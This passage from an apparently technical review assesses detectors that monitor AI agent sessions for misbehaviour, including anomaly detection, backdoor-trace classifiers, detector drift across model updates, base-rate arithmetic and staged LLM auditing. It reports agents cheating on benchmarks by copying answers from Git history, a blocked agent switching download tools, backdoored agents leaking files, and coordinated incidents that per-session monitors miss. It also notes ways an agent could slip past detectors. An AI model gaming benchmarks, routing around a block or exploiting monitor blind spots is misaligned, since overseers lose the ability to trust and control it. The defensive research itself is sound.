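Past traces are very unlikely to have contained such a case. Many of the individual steps probably resembled earlier break-ins, so a classifier might have flagged some of the sessions. But the coordination was unfamiliar, and a classifier that scores sessions one at a time cannot represent it, since each agent's share may look minor by itself. ACE would not have prepared a detector for coordination either, because King and colleagues limited the corpus to single agents in single sessions.

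OpenAI later reported that its strengthened monitoring had flagged a simulation of the incident. This is useful evidence that the company had closed a known gap, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would have caught the original incident, because the people who strengthened it already knew what had happened. Testing readiness for the next unfamiliar incident would require a simulation designed by people who didn't help build the monitoring, and whose plans its developers hadn't seen.

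### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

One proposed remedy is a reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. The classifier passes a session to a person instead of classifying it when the score is too close to the boundary. In the deletion example, it might refer every session that scores between −1 and 1. This helps with ambiguous thefts but not with the wrongful deletion, whose score is −4. If the score is the *z* of a logistic regression, −4 means a 1.8% probability of misbehaviour. The score is this low because the session contains none of the signs the classifier was trained to detect, and it doesn't reflect whether the session is strange in another respect.

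Open-set recognition adds a check for whether a case is unlike the training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer et al., 2013) formalised the problem of classifying cases when some belong to classes absent from training. Its central idea is to penalise a classifier for assigning known classes to regions far from any training example. Such a system can label a session satisfactory, known misbehaviour or unknown. It would label the 1,000 deletions "unknown" because they are far from every training session of either label.

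The requested clean-up is just as far from the training examples and would get the same label. Open-set recognition therefore has the same difficulty with harmless new behaviour as a one-class model. It does allow sessions classified as a known kind of theft to go straight to the security team, while unfamiliar sessions go into a separate queue that reviewers can handle differently, perhaps by checking the user's request first.

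Measuring distance also works only if the features capture what makes a session unusual. If a developer drops deletion counts because they don't help separate thefts from ordinary work, a wrongful deletion can have the same features as an ordinary edit, and no distance measure can then tell them apart. It therefore makes sense to keep features that don't help detect known families of misbehaviour, since they may help detect new ones.

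### Outliers and labels in training

Another approach is to train the detector on a wider range of examples to reject. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) trained detectors with a large auxiliary collection of outliers, hoping this would help them recognise outliers that were not in the collection. For agents, the collection might include traces from unrelated software, sessions from attack benchmarks, or real sessions with pieces shuffled or replaced.

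Outlier exposure fits the theory of Steinwart and colleagues well, because the auxiliary collection is in effect a sample from the background, and they allow for a background that a developer can sample from without knowing its formula. But the choice of collection matters as much as the choice of background did in the example with logarithms. If all the outliers are traces of web servers, the detector may learn only to distinguish agents from web servers, and would then treat an agent that deletes the wrong files as normal.

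Deep SAD starts from a one-class model and adds whatever labels are available. Ruff and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. A neural network φ turns each session into a point, and training tries to place ordinary sessions close to a fixed centre *c*. For an unlabelled session, which the method presumes to be mostly normal, the cost is the squared distance

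‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖²

For a session labelled as an anomaly, the cost is the inverse, multiplied by a weight η:

η / ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖²

With η = 1, a labelled theft at a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre has a loss of 4, and one at a squared distance of 4 has a loss of 0.25. Training therefore pushes known thefts away from the centre without requiring them to form a cluster. A new session's anomaly score is its distance from the centre, so the detector can flag a family of misbehaviour that has no labels. However, the network was trained on ordinary sessions and thefts, so it might place wrongful deletions near the centre, where the detector would miss them.

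Training on labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other kinds of anomaly. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate and found that training on a biased set of labelled anomalies could improve detection of some classes and harm detection of others. None of the paper's data sets contained system calls, but the same effect could easily occur with them.

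For example, suppose an operator accepts false alarms on 1% of satisfactory sessions. Before the detector is trained on any labels, 1% of those sessions have an anomaly score above 4, so the operator sets the threshold at 4, and the detector flags a wrongful deletion that scores 5. The operator then adds labelled thefts, and the detector learns to give more weight to outside connections. Satisfactory sessions that download many packages now score higher, so the operator has to raise the threshold to 6 to keep false alarms at 1%. The wrongful deletion still scores 5, so the detector now misses it.

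An operator can use existing labels to check whether training on one family of misbehaviour makes the detector worse at catching others. For example, the operator can train the detector once without labels and once with labels for thefts only, then compare recall on every other family at the same false-positive rate. If the theft labels reduce recall on other families, the operator has to decide whether the gain on thefts is worth the loss.

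### A one-class model alongside the classifier

Using separate detectors for misuse and anomalies means that one model doesn't have to detect both. Some of the hybrid systems that Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues describe use the two kinds of detection together. In the simplest arrangement, the system flags a session if either detector does. The wrongful deletion then raises an alarm even if the classifier gives a very high probability that it is harmless, and labelled thefts can't weaken the one-class model because it isn't trained on them.

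Using a one-class model alongside the classifier raises the false-positive rate. If the classifier flags 1% of satisfactory sessions and the one-class model flags 2%, together they flag between 2% and 3%, depending on how many they both flag. If the classifier catches 20% of a new family and the one-class model catches 60%, together they catch between 60% and 80%. An operator who can't handle more alarms in total has to raise both thresholds, and so catches more misbehaviour from new families but less from known ones.

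Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would remove most of the benefit for new families, because the one-class model's alarms could be discarded when the classifier had not been trained on that kind of misbehaviour. A better compromise is to limit the alerts from each detector separately. For example, the operator might send reviewers all of the classifier's flags but only the 20 most unusual sessions each day from the one-class model.

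The arrangement looks sensible, but it has not been tested on agents. If satisfactory sessions vary so much that the one-class model ranks sessions no better than the LSTM did in ACE, adding it will raise more alarms and catch little misbehaviour. An agent that adapts to the detector is a harder problem, because it can look for actions that neither model flags.

### Searching for new patterns without labels

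An operator can use software to help people find new families of misbehaviour, instead of relying on a detector to classify them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) call this unsupervised monitoring in *Hodoscope*. Their tool looks for actions that are much more common in one group of sessions than in others, such as those from one model among several on the same benchmark. A person then decides whether the difference matters.

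The tool, also called Hodoscope, splits each agent's record into tool calls. A language model summarises each call without the details of the particular project, so that a search through one code base resembles a search through another. A second model converts the summaries into numbers, and a further step places them on a flat map with similar actions close together. At each point *p* on the map, Hodoscope compares the density of actions from one group, *g*, with the average density in the other groups:

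Δ(*p*) = density in group *g* − average density in the other groups

If the density at one point is 0.09 for one model and 0.01 and 0.02 for two others, the difference between the first model and the mean of the others is 0.09 − 0.015 = 0.075, and the map highlights that region. The tool selects actions for a reviewer to read first by giving priority to those with large differences that are not close to actions already chosen, so the reviewer sees several patterns instead of many copies of one.

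Zhong and colleagues used this method to find a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must re-create code removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's Git history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers fixed the fault, MiniMax-M2.5's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 percentage points.

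The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour.

| Sessions | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder | 3 | 29 |

The savings are substantial, but the tests were favourable. The last two involved misbehaviour that was already known, although the researchers say they searched for the SWE-bench fault blind. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench tasks only by cheating, and the comparison group was made up of ordinary tasks, so the grouping itself helped to reveal the misbehaviour. In Commit0, copying was so common that a random search would have found it after about six actions. The fault had gone unnoticed because nobody had looked at the actions in that way, which is an argument for routine searches of any kind.

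Hodoscope depends on differences between groups. If every model had copied from the Git history equally often, the map would have shown no difference. A serious incident might also involve only one action, which is unlikely to form a visible cluster. The suspicious cluster in the SWE-bench case had 79 of 4,006 actions (2%). Hodoscope works on tool calls, so it can't detect what a subprocess does unless somebody adapts it to system calls. An operator could try this by comparing the programs, files and hosts in sessions from different agent versions or different kinds of task.

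Judges need such searches too, because they may overlook a form of cheating that nobody has pointed out. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, an action in which an agent used `git log` to retrieve the answer to a SWE-bench task. It called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

The findings can then be used to improve supervised detection. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of behaviour found with Hodoscope to the prompts of weaker judges, AUROC rose by up to 0.065. The equivalent for a classifier trained on system calls would be to label the newly found sessions and retrain it. Human reviewers would have to identify the first cases of a new family before the classifier could be trained to detect later ones.

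### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could start with the data already in ACE, training a classifier on one family, then two, and so on up to six, and each time measuring recall on a family absent from training. The total number of sessions should stay the same to keep the comparison fair. If recall on absent families rose steadily as training covered more families, that would support the view that misbehaviour has common features a classifier can learn. If recall stayed flat, or varied widely with the choice of families, that would favour the critics' view.

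The same experiment should include one-class models, Deep SAD and a pair of detectors working together, all with the same features and false-positive rate. The researchers would have to mask addresses and file names and set thresholds without using data from the absent family. A stricter version would also hold out the way the attack reaches the agent and use test sessions from another team's laboratory.

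Even then, the people who stage the attacks decide what counts as a new family. The most convincing evidence would come from real incidents later than the training data. An operator would freeze each detector on a set date, run it on all sessions from the following year, and have reviewers check the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers would decide whether each incident belonged to an old or new family before seeing any scores, because knowing that a detector had missed an incident could bias them towards calling it new.

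Such a test would need many incidents, so it would take a long time or require companies to cooperate. If a detector caught 15 of 30 incidents from new families, its true recall could be from about a third to two-thirds, so a modest difference between two detectors would prove little. Several operators could pool their results without sharing the traces if they agreed in advance on the families and the false-positive rate. If supervised classifiers caught most of the new incidents at that rate, the lack of labels for new families would be a much weaker objection to using them. If they missed incidents that one-class models caught, operators would have good reason to accept the extra alarms from one-class models.

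## What happens when the agent, its model or its tools change

A detector trained a year ago is probably scoring sessions from software that has changed since then. The agent's maker updates the language model and the program around it, users add tools, and the operator may change the rules. Any of these changes can make the training data out of date, even if no new kinds of misbehaviour appear.

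In 2009, Li, Gao and Reiter pointed out in *Automatically Adapting a Trained Anomaly Detector to Software Patches* that patching a program can make a detector trained on its system calls too inaccurate to use. Retraining required new traces from an attack-free copy of the real environment, which took effort to set up. They instead compared the machine code of the old and new versions, kept the parts of the detector's model that still applied, and added only what the changes required. This method could help when the program around a language model is updated, but not when the language model itself changes, because nobody can read a language model's behaviour from its code in this way.

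### Three ways for a detector to become outdated

Suppose an agent normally opens about four files per session under `/tmp`, the Linux folder for temporary files. Stealing credentials adds another four, so the detector flags sessions with more than six.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory behaviour changes | An update makes the agent store ten temporary files in every session | The detector flags ordinary work |
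| Known misbehaviour looks different | An update makes the agent keep its own data in memory, so a theft leaves only four files | The detector misses thefts |
| "Satisfactory" has a new meaning | The operator bans uploads to outside services that it used to allow | The detector passes sessions that the operator now rejects |

New ordinary behaviour changes *P*(*x* | satisfactory), where *x* is a session's features, and a new form of old misbehaviour changes *P*(*x* | non-satisfactory). A new policy on what counts as satisfactory changes *P*(non-satisfactory | *x*), even if the agent behaves exactly as before. An operator may notice the changes in behaviour by monitoring the features, but can't detect a change of policy this way.

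### Ordinary agent work and old alarms

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, gives examples of acceptable behaviour that resembles old attacks. It uses seven days of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026 to examine programs that coding agents started and that set off rules written to catch human attackers. Counted by the number of machines, 56.2% of the blocked activity fell under credential access and 28.8% under execution, which means running suspicious code.

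In one case, Claude Code used a browser automation add-on that decrypted the browser's stored credentials. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, but it is exactly what the rule is meant to block. In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with `certutil`, a Windows program that attackers often misuse for downloads. After Sophos' software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to `bitsadmin`, which attackers also often misuse. Analysts used to treat such switching as a sign of a human intruder. Sophos has also had to tighten a rule more than five years old, because agents now write PowerShell commands in a style that once suggested an attempt to hide something.

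These were hand-written rules, but a classifier trained on traces from before coding agents became common would probably have learned similar associations. The percentages are shares of the alarms, so they don't show what share of agents' sessions set one off, and Sophos calls the data a first pass. It argues that some of this activity is risky whoever starts it, so the alarms weren't necessarily all mistakes. Operators therefore have to decide what agents may do before anyone can label these sessions.

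### Sanna's test on six language models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) reports the most alarming result on changed models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Sanna collected 1,198 traces, half benign and half backdoored, from agents running on six language models: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B) and one each from Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The traces record steps and tool calls, not system calls.

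Sanna simulated two kinds of backdoor. One added three to five malicious examples to the agent's instructions, so that words such as "confidential" made the agent gather files and include their contents in its answer. The other replaced tools with versions that copied whatever they accessed to a simulated outside server.

Sanna computed 51 features from each trace: 12 on the choice of tools, 15 on the sequence of actions, 14 on the flow of data and 10 on timing. For each of six language models, Sanna trained a random forest on 160 of that model's traces and tested it on 40 held-out traces from every model, which gave 36 combinations of training and test model. Sanna then tried three ways of using traces from all six models.

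| Method | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six detectors | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Train on all six models together | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Train on all six, with the model's identity as a feature | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Since half of the traces were backdoored, 49.2% accuracy is no better than guessing. Voting helped little because, for any trace, five of the six detectors had been trained on traces from a different model.

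Sanna recommends adding the model's identity, but this accounts for only 0.8 percentage points of the improvement, or about two traces if the six test sets held 240 in total. Nearly all the improvement came from training on labelled traces from every model. Because the combined training included all six models, the 90.6% doesn't measure how well the detector would do on a seventh. Training on five models and testing on the sixth would have measured this with the same data.

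Sanna attributes the gap mainly to timing, because five of the ten timing features varied greatly between models and none of the 15 sequence features did. But the agents reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, so the timing features also reflect hardware, network delays and server load, as Sanna acknowledges. The same model on a slower server might look like a different model. Retraining without the timing features would show how much of the gap they cause, but the paper reports no such run.

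Other details make the size of the gap uncertain. With 40 test traces, a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 97% could produce a result of 92.5%. Some figures, such as 54.0% for the best transfer between two models, can't come from 40 traces. The paper reports that agents with malicious examples in their instructions read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 in benign runs. A difference that large should help a detector on any model, yet the paper describes each model's most informative feature as only weakly related to the label. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can fail on a new model, but weak evidence that its accuracy will usually drop to chance.

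### ACE's test on another agent

King and colleagues changed both the language model and the agent's software, and most of their detectors did better than Sanna's. They recorded 592 sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2 in a small Python program of their own, instead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. They dropped 15 ambiguous sessions, which left 367 malicious and 210 non-malicious ones.

For each of five attack families, they trained detectors on ACE sessions from that family and tested them on the same family under the new agent. This separates the effect of changing the software from the effect of unseen attack families. XGBoost, TabPFN and the LLM judge used system calls and text, while the fine-tuned Llama used only system calls. The scores are AUROCs.

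| Detector | Command injection | Credential theft | Injected file writes | Resource exhaustion | Log tampering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.995 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.842 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.849 |
| TabPFN | 0.487 | 0.418 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.535 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-80B as a judge | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

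The averages for XGBoost and Llama are encouraging, but all three trained detectors did worst on the credential theft family. The scores of 0.605 and 0.718 on that family should worry an operator who cares most about stolen keys.

TabPFN's average was far below those of the other three detectors, although it had slightly outscored XGBoost on absent families in ACE. On credential theft it tended to rank attacks below benign sessions. King and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the sessions, measured how much the result changed, and traced the problem to the number of distinct paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code always keeps temporary files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The new agent kept tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions.

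A decision tree handles such a value fairly well. If no training session had a count of zero, a zero follows the same branch as the lowest count in training, and a tree that never tests the feature ignores it. TabPFN uses all the features jointly, so a value absent from the training data can change how the session's other features affect the prediction. The zeros appeared in only some sessions, for reasons unrelated to attacks, which could easily scramble the ranking. This explanation is plausible, but King and colleagues report no test of TabPFN without the feature, so other differences may have contributed.

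It is also unclear how much the change of agent reduced performance. XGBoost's 0.842 is well below its 0.988 on familiar attacks, which suggests a substantial loss. That is a fairer comparison than with its 0.850 on absent families in ACE, but the tasks and the amount of training data still differ along with the agent. King and colleagues warn against treating any of these differences in score as the effect of the new software alone.

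The test was also narrow. The malicious sessions came from 13 designs and the benign ones from seven, including arithmetic and code review. The same researchers built both collections with the same recorder and simulated network, and they reused three of ACE's altered tools. The judge's score may have been near-perfect partly because these attacks were easy to tell apart from simple benign tasks.

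### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Sanna reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, while King and colleagues report AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. If a slower language model raised all the scores above the threshold without changing their order, the detector would flag everything. Its accuracy on balanced data would fall to 50%, but its AUROC would stay the same. New thresholds would recover much of the lost accuracy if Sanna's detectors failed this way, but if their rankings were also random, only new training data or different features would help.

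The features also differ. King and colleagues' system-call features are based on counts and exclude delays, which varied most between Sanna's models. Their detectors also had more training data for most families. But King and colleagues tested only one new agent, while Sanna tested 30 transfers between models, and TabPFN's result shows how much one feature can change the outcome.

### New tools and new benchmarks

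*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measured the effect of new tools by hiding a growing share of tool names from detectors that had trained on them. A recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 with every name visible to 0.674 with none. At its original threshold, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A logistic regression on features that named no tools, such as session length, kept an AUROC of 0.830. The more complex detectors lost their advantage over this regression once about half the tool calls used unfamiliar names.

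The network represented every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" input, which never occurred in training, so the network had learned nothing useful about that input. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely eliminated the false alarms. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and AUROC with all tool names hidden rose to 0.794. System-call detectors largely avoid the problem of new names, but the `/tmp` count shows that a known feature can still take values not seen in training.

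The same study trained five detectors on one set of agent sessions, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. All five scored between 0.47 and 0.52, although the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. One reason is that the detectors could learn patterns that came only from how the training data were made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74.2% of benign sessions and 4.6% of attacked ones, a difference unrelated to hijacking. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered the scores most.

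An LLM judge trained on neither benchmark scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. It compared each action with the user's request, a relationship that probably changes less between agents than call counts do. The score may be inflated because Meta, which released the judge's prompt, had evaluated it on AgentDojo. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts were less stable than its rankings. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of benign AgentDojo sessions but 31.3% of AgentDrift sessions without an attack. An operator who switches to a judge still has to check it on local sessions.

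### Keeping a detector up to date

An operator can estimate how fast a detector ages by training it on older sessions and testing it on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (2018) promoted this practice for classifiers of Android malware, after showing that evaluations which ignored dates could hide a classifier's real performance. It summarises a series of test periods by the area under the performance curve over time. If a detector's recall in four successive months is 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, the area is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring months:

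(85% + 70% + 55%) / 3 = 70%

A detector with a steady recall of 70% gets the same figure, so the operator should also look at the monthly results. For agents, the operator should split the tests by version too, because one update can change more in a day than users do in six months.

Between tests, the operator can compare the features of new sessions with those of the training data, which requires no labels. A common measure is the population stability index. It sorts a feature's values into ranges and adds up the following over the ranges, where *q* is a range's share of the training sessions and *p* its share of the new ones:

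(*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Values above about 0.25 conventionally count as a large shift. The `/tmp` count was zero 0% of the time in ACE and 57% of the time under the new agent. The formula can't divide by zero, so suppose the training share is 0.1%. The index is then 3.6 for the zeros plus 0.5 for everything else, or 4.1. This check would have warned an operator of the shift before TabPFN scored any sessions. It wouldn't show whether the shift was harmless, since a wave of attacks can also change the features.

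Dropping features tied to one agent, such as delays or the `/tmp` count, makes a detector more portable but also removes evidence, since thieves sometimes leave stolen data in temporary files. A compromise is to measure each feature relative to what that agent normally does, for example by counting only the `/tmp` paths beyond its usual number. The operator would need some benign sessions from the new version but no examples of misbehaviour. One could test this on Sanna's data by rescaling each model's features with its benign traces and then repeating the 36 combinations.

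Resetting the threshold is another easy repair. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, a logistic regression that used tool names wrongly flagged 50% to 72% of sessions in new domains. Using 200 unlabelled sessions to reset the threshold to the old alarm rate cut this to 22% to 31% on average. But a new threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks sessions, so it can't correct cases where harmless sessions score higher than harmful ones.

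Retraining is the more thorough remedy, but it requires labels from the new agent. Sanna suggests retraining every quarter and after major updates, with at least 100 traces from a new model before deployment. Satisfactory sessions accumulate quickly, but real misbehaviour may take months to appear. An operator can get examples sooner by replaying old staged attacks. King and colleagues' labelling tests worked on the Mistral sessions without changes, and running the agent for all 4,047 original ACE sessions cost only about $164. However, instructions that worked on the old model may fail on a new one, leaving few successful attacks to train on. Replays also cover only attacks that someone has already designed.

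When the operator's policy changes, some existing recordings need new labels, but no new recordings are needed. For example, if the operator bans uploads it used to allow, reviewers have to find the old sessions with such uploads and change their labels. Until they finish, the operator can enforce the ban with a hand-written rule or add a sentence about it to an LLM judge's prompt.

The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that malware classifiers could remain inconsistent over time even with regular retraining, so each retrained detector needs its own test on later sessions.

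### A comparison that changes one thing at a time

To find out which changes matter, researchers could run the same tasks and staged attacks on every combination of, say, four language models and four agent programs, all on the same hardware. They would train a detector on most of the combinations, then test it on a model left out of training, on an agent program left out of training, and on both at once. For each test, they should report AUROC, along with recall and the false-positive rate at the original threshold, and then repeat the test without timing features or agent-specific paths.

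If a new model reduced accuracy only slightly and a new agent program reduced it a lot, operators could keep their detectors through most model updates and retrain only when the surrounding software changed. If both changes preserved the ranking of sessions but made the threshold wrong, a few hundred unlabelled sessions might be enough to correct the detector. Sanna's pessimism would be justified if detectors ranked sessions no better than chance for most unseen models, even without timing features.

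The researchers should then add labelled sessions from the new agent, perhaps 10, 50, 100 and 500, until the detector regains its earlier accuracy. Operators could use the result to judge whether supervised detection is practical for software that changes every few weeks. If the detector needed only 20 new examples of misbehaviour, replaying attacks could restore it within days, but if it needed 500, it might be out of date again before anyone had finished labelling them.

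## Rare misbehaviour and the cost of false alarms

A detector can stay accurate through every update and still be impractical for the people who read its alarms, because most of the alarms are false. Researchers often test on collections in which a third or more of the sessions are non-satisfactory. In an operator's ordinary traffic, the share may be one in a hundred or one in a thousand, so the same error rates make a much larger share of the alarms false.

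### From error rates to alarms

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all sessions that are non-satisfactory. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the detector correctly flags a share *rb* of all sessions and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*). Bayes' rule then gives

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 sessions with a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%, roughly the accuracy that Sanna reported on familiar models.

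| Base rate | Non-satisfactory sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 930 | 639 | 59% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 93 | 703 | 12% | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 709 | 1.3% | 0.093% |

The last column shows the false-positive rate at which precision is one half, *f* = *rb* / (1 − *b*). When misbehaviour is rare, this is close to *rb*, so if the base rate falls tenfold, the false-positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep precision at one half. Better recall raises precision very little. At a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise it only from 11.7% to 12.5%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 21%.

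In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that this arithmetic limits the whole field. He imagined a site with one security officer, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so that 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of these would need a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

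*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of university lecture slides, highlights Axelsson's advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. At a base rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 7.1% produces between seven and eight false alarms for every true one.

Axelsson's example is harsher than an agent operator's situation because his detector judges single records, while a detector that scores whole sessions has only one chance per session to be wrong. If a detector scored each of the 3,500 events in an average ACE session and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000, it would raise a false alarm in about 3.4% of satisfactory sessions, assuming independent errors.

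### What the published scores leave open

AUROC is a poor guide to precision when misbehaviour is rare. King and colleagues' best detector on system calls had an AUROC of 0.977 on familiar attacks. A detector could get that score by ranking 2.3% of satisfactory sessions as more suspicious than every bad one. With 100 bad sessions in 10,000, the operator would then have to read 228 false alarms before the first true one, and precision could never exceed 31%. A detector could also get that score by ranking 2.3% of bad sessions as less suspicious than every satisfactory one, in which case the operator could catch the other 97.7% without any false alarms. Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would distinguish these cases.

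Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* satisfactory sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An operator who needs a rate below 0.093% would have to test the detector on more than 3,200 satisfactory sessions without one false alarm, and ACE has 2,293.

About 37% of the scored sessions in ACE were malicious. This share has no direct effect on AUROC, but it inflates precision. At a threshold with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, precision would be 90% on ACE but 14% at a base rate of 1%. The share also inflates average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each malicious session in the ranked list. A detector that ranked sessions at random would have an average precision of about 0.37 on ACE and about 0.01 at a base rate of 1%, so the ACE figure does not predict average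 precision in ordinary use.

### Correcting scores from balanced training data

Many classifiers, including Sanna's, are trained on equal numbers of good and bad sessions. Their scores therefore estimate the probability of misbehaviour as if half of all sessions were bad, which greatly overstates the risk in ordinary use.

The correction again uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds. If a share *t* of the training sessions was non-satisfactory, a score *p* already includes the odds *t* / (1 − *t*). Dividing these out and multiplying by the real base-rate odds gives the corrected probability *p*′:

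*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*) / *t* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

For a classifier trained on balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds of misbehaviour are 9 to 1. If the base rate of misbehaviour is 1%, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 0.091, a probability of 8.3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probability is 0.9%. In logistic regression, the correction changes only the constant term, which falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, at a base rate of 1%.

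The correction can't repair a poor ranking, and neither can a new threshold. The correction also assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mixture and that good and bad sessions each look the same in use as they did in training. A new agent version can break the second assumption, and so can training on staged attacks that only loosely resemble real ones.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

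Even a precision of 12% may be acceptable if misses are expensive enough. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing a session has an expected cost of *p*′*M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*′)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p*′ > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wasted review costs $20 and a miss costs $2,000, the operator should flag every session with a corrected probability above about 1%. For a classifier trained on balanced data, this threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.50 at a base rate of 1%, and 0.91 at a base rate of 0.1%. In the example with 93 true alarms and 703 false ones, the false alarms would cost about $14,000, and the true alarms would save $186,000 if each came early enough to prevent the loss.

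This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a detector on precision alone, but the harm from missed misbehaviour and from false alarms is hard to estimate. A leaked key may do thousands of times as much harm as an unnecessary web search, so one threshold for all misbehaviour will be wrong for most of it. False alarms take up reviewers' time, and they do further harm if they make reviewers careless, as Axelsson feared. If reviewers came to recognise only half of the true alarms, the detector's 93 detections would fall to about 47. The risk is real for agents, because only 3.4% of the flagged sessions in Snowflake's review were confirmed detections.

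### Sending selected sessions to a costlier check

Staged review makes low precision acceptable. A fast classifier scores every session, and a slower check, such as an LLM judge, examines only the sessions the classifier selects. Suppose the classifier with 93% recall selects 796 of 10,000 sessions, and a judge then correctly flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That leaves 84 true alarms and 35 false ones, a precision of 70%, and the judge examines only 8% of all sessions.

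The judge's 5% false-positive rate has to hold for the sessions the classifier selects, though, and these are the hardest to judge. Authorised security work that looks like an attack to the classifier may also look like one to the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless sessions it received, 281 false alarms would remain and precision would be 23%. The judge also can't catch the seven bad sessions that the classifier let through, so the classifier needs a low threshold.

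In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a staged design that checks an agent's actions before they run. The first stage uses rules rather than a trained classifier. Some rules examine only the pending action, and others look for sequences, such as access to sensitive data followed by an outbound transfer. When a rule matches, an LLM auditor reads the task and the recent record and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

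Another language model writes the rules and the auditor's instructions. In each round it sees examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs and proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if it raises

*J* = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / initial token cost)

The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and a language model agreed about the outcome, which removed many ambiguous cases. The 149 test runs, 81 of them unsafe, came from tasks that were not used for tuning.

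| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules and instructions after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuned selection used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and produced half as many false positives, but had lower recall. It missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the benchmark recorded by element number, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

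The accuracy figures are less certain than the savings. The model's provider refused some audit requests because the traces contained harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the 59 detections depended on this, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6%. The false-positive rate of 5.9% is based on four false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%. The measured rate on a separate validation set was 24.2%. Even if the test figures were exact, precision would be only about 11% if 1% of runs were unsafe.

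### Estimating what the first screen missed

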